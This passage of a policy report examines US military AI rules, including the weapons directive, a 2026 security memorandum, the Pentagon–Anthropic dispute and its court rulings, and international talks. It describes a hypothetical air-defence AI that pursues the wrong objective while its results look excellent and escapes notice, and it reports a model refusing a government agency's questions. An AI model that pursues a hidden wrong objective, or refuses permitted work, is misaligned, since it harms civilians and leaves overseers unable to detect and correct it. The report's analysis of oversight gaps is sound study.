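As written, the directive covers misalignment. It counts any inability to perform as intended as a failure, and its definition of "unintended engagement" includes harm to bystanders beyond what the commander intended. If debris from the city's interceptions killed people in the villages, those interceptions could count as unintended engagements even though every interceptor hit its missile.

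But someone would have to find out that the system was pursuing the wrong objective. The directive requires testers to analyse unanticipated behaviour and units to monitor systems in service. If both rely on damage reports that leave out the villages, the senior officials will see excellent results and approve the system. They would probably stop a weapon that visibly failed its tests, but they would be much less likely to stop one that performed well while pursuing the wrong objective.

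One requirement helps with a different problem, a system whose goal nobody can change. Before a weapon enters service, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. With this requirement in place, the city could have changed its system before the relief flights arrived. The requirement keeps a misaligned system correctable, but it does not help anyone notice that the system needs correcting.

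### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

President Trump signed a broader set of instructions, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026. It requires every AI system that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. *Steerability* is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action.

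Steerability is close to what alignment researchers want. A test that measured it would catch a system that performs well for the wrong reasons, but no reliable test exists. A military command could more easily claim controllability, because an officer who watches the interception figures and can retrain the system is monitoring outcomes and can correct them. She might still miss the deaths in the villages, depending on which outcomes she monitors.

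In his memorandum on national security AI, Trump ordered defence and intelligence officials to submit standard testing methods within 120 days (by 3 October) and called for more research on steerability and controllability. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. He and Horowitz assess the memorandum in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

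The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control "to accomplish a lawful objective". Neither software nor a supplier is part of it. Trump accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight, but he sets no minimum for US systems.

Horowitz sees more continuity than change from the Biden administration's policy, and supports making commanders accountable for how their forces use AI. He doubts that everyone will trust this White House to enforce the rules, since accountability works only if those in charge respect other institutions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, is harsher. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

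Accountability gives commanders a reason to look for problems, but it works mainly after someone has traced harm to a decision. An officer who expects to be blamed for civilian deaths may order a survey of local villages, but she has less reason to order one if she expects nobody to count the deaths.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

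Suppose the company that supplies the city's model discovers, from another customer's records, that the model tends to maximize interceptions rather than protect people. Under this arrangement, the company could warn the command but could not suspend the system. That is sensible if a sudden shutdown during a raid would kill more people than the flaw. But the safeguard fails if the official who receives the warning is satisfied with the system and does nothing.

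### The overdue revision of the directive

Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered it to review the text every year afterwards. No revised version appears to have been public by early December. The department may have finished one without publishing it, and some of the new policy may be in a classified annex that Trump also ordered. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so legislators could know more than the public.

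The 2023 version of the directive should still apply until a replacement takes effect. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and argues for tightening the definitions without rewriting the directive.

Better definitions would settle which systems need a review but would not help reviewers detect a wrong objective. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre suggests a more useful starting point, which is to treat scheming by an AI system as a new kind of insider threat. To guard against spying, armed forces investigate a person's background, limit her access and watch for unusual activity, even when she does her job well. A directive that treated AI systems this way would have officials look for misalignment in systems with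 good records, whereas the present one leaves them to rely mostly on performance.

Scharre also argues that military AI is held back by slow purchasing, bureaucracy and a military culture that resists change, rather than by ethical rules. He notes that after the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, US forces lost trust in the system and effectively took it out of action for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

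### AI that starts actions under human monitoring

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what US forces attack. It did not publish the new text, but Bloomberg obtained it in June and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop who initiates actions. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war and enemies' advances may require fully autonomous systems.

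The Pentagon replied that it ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the doctrine's new chapter describes a possible future rather than current practice. The statement must also leave out older automated weapons, since a Patriot battery in automatic mode can fire without a human order, as one did in 2003. The Pentagon did not explain which operational decisions it considers critical.

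A person on the loop monitors actions that an AI system has started. She could stop a strike that looks wrong if she had enough time, but would have little reason to stop one that looks ordinary.

The doctrine addresses some of these dangers. It warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, and acknowledges a need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which it does not supply. It also foresees AI verifying data by comparing several sources. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could check proposed targets against public sources such as Google Maps. Such a check might well have flagged the school in Minab. It protects well against false records, but a misaligned system can choose the wrong targets even when every record is correct.

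### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth also announced a planned Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to expand the department's use of autonomous systems. It would be led by a four-star officer and be the first new US combatant command since Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

By early December the command was still mostly a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department had approved its mission and wanted it operating by 1 October 2027. Officials were to consult Congress on its powers by the end of December and send Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027. A new combatant command of this kind needs legislation, but the planners noted that Hegseth could delegate powers he already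 has if Congress does not act.

The mission statement Vincent quotes is about building affordable unmanned systems quickly and at scale, and mentions neither testing nor human oversight. The command would still have to follow Directive 3000.09, which applies throughout the department. A single headquarters could help people find misaligned systems if it collected reports of failures from all the armed services, because failures that look like bad luck in one unit may form a clear pattern across fifty. If Congress and Hegseth judge the command only by how many drones it delivers, its officers will have little reason to look for these patterns.

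### Anthropic's two restrictions

A supplier can also try to set limits by prohibiting certain military uses of its product. The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks, including for operations in the Iran war. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post on the later court ruling.

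In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The restriction on weapons might not have blocked anything the department was doing at the time. The department said in June that its AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. The two sides were arguing mostly about who could decide to change that.

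### The case for the department

A commander has to know before a battle whether her tools will work. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, reports evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports linked the executive's questions to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, and Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. If the city's system suddenly treated a raid as a prohibited use, its crew could lose the few seconds they needed to take over.

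The department could not avoid this risk by keeping its existing version of Claude, because it would eventually need newer ones. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch", but it shapes Claude's behaviour in training.

There is also a democratic objection. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but the public cannot vote out a company's board. If one supplier may forbid autonomous weapons, another may forbid the defence of a particular ally, and a government that depends on both would have to fit its foreign policy to their contracts. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

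The department feared a form of misalignment, as this report uses the term. If a supplier trains a model to refuse certain orders, the model pursues a different objective from the one its operators intend, even if the supplier has good reasons.

### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. It also opposed domestic mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

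A developer sees more of its model's failures than any single customer does, so when it refuses to supply the model for a certain use, the refusal is evidence about how well the model works as well as a moral stand. Requiring only that a use be lawful also sets a low standard of safety. Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban any particular weapon, and using a system may not be clearly illegal in advance even if it makes far more mistakes than a sensible commander would accept.

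Anthropic had stated its restrictions in its contracts. A commander who knows in advance that she cannot use a model to fire weapons can choose another system for that job, so a disclosed restriction is much less dangerous than an unexpected refusal. If the government punishes suppliers that disclose limits, other suppliers have a reason to keep quiet about what their models cannot safely do.

The democratic objection is strongest against a company that could stop a system during an operation. It is weaker against a company that declines in advance to sell its product for one purpose, because the government can buy from a competitor or develop its own. The reliability argument can justify a restriction only while the technology remains unreliable. Anthropic has commercial and political interests, so someone else would need to judge when the technology has become reliable.

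Unlike most government rules, Anthropic's restriction keeps a misaligned model away from autonomous weapons even if nobody has noticed the misalignment. But it would not stop the same model from ranking targets for people to approve.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February 2026. According to the company's published account, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes. The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also kept its models in the cloud rather than on the weapons, and kept its own safety software running.

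The clause limiting weapons therefore depends partly on rules that the department writes. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person in the loop, so the clause may already permit some autonomous uses, and a looser directive would permit more. Relying on the department's rules answers the objection that a company should not overrule public authority, but it adds little protection against a government that sets its standard too low. OpenAI's technical safeguards could add more protection, because its staff may notice misbehaviour that the department's users miss.

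### What the courts decided

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so two courts heard the dispute. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She observed that the department kept pursuing a contract with the company right after calling it a threat, which does not suggest that it really feared sabotage.

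On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority read the law to cover any supplier who could manipulate a product to make it fail, whatever the motive, and so did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who accepted the department's worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

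Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect the government against sabotage, not against a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority also gave weight to the ongoing war. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

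Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November and denied that the case raised legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

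By late November, the full court had apparently not decided whether to take the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects that it will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court changes the ruling, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work its contractors do for it.

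Neither court decided how much human control an autonomous weapon needs. The appeals court considered whether the department had reasonably identified a risk from its supplier, not whether the department's own use of AI was safe. A misaligned system that accepts every order would pose no problem under that ruling. Nguyen thinks Congress should settle who decides how much control is required, by putting the revised weapons rules and the main safeguards into law. Legislation would at least stop an administration from quietly lowering the standard, though legislators would find it just as hard to define a test for a wrong objective.

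### The United Kingdom and China

British policy resembles the American directive. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be real-time supervision, or a commander can set the system's limits before using it. The city's two-hour authority to fire in one sector could qualify.

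The British rule would therefore contain a misaligned system only if the limits were tight enough. In 2024 the ministry added more detailed requirements for managing AI risks throughout a system's life, but much of the evidence would still come from the ministry's own tests and reports.

China has published no comparable approval procedure. Its 2022 UN paper defines unacceptable weapons as those that are lethal, act without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The last feature nearly describes goal misgeneralisation. But a weapon must have all five features, so one that people can still switch off is not covered, even if it is misaligned or obviously unreliable.

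### The talks at the United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant" and wants them banned. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on these weapons, with 166 states in favor and three against.

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that states have used to restrict incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a new rule. In 2019 they agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. From 2023 a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible agreement, which was due before the treaty's review conference in November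 2026.

The conference ended with an agreement to keep working for two more years, but no commitment to a binding treaty. For now, the existing law of war is the main common standard, and investigators usually apply it after an attack has visibly harmed civilians. If someone reported the deaths from the debris falling on the villages, a court could rule that the command had broken the law by taking too few precautions. Applying the law this way would not reveal a system that had learned the wrong objective but had so far harmed nobody.

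A future instrument could do more if it limited the targets, area and duration of autonomous attacks, as the ICRC proposes. The experts' drafts also refer to human judgement and control appropriate to the context. If states adopt that phrase without agreeing on what it requires, each defence ministry will keep deciding for itself what is appropriate.
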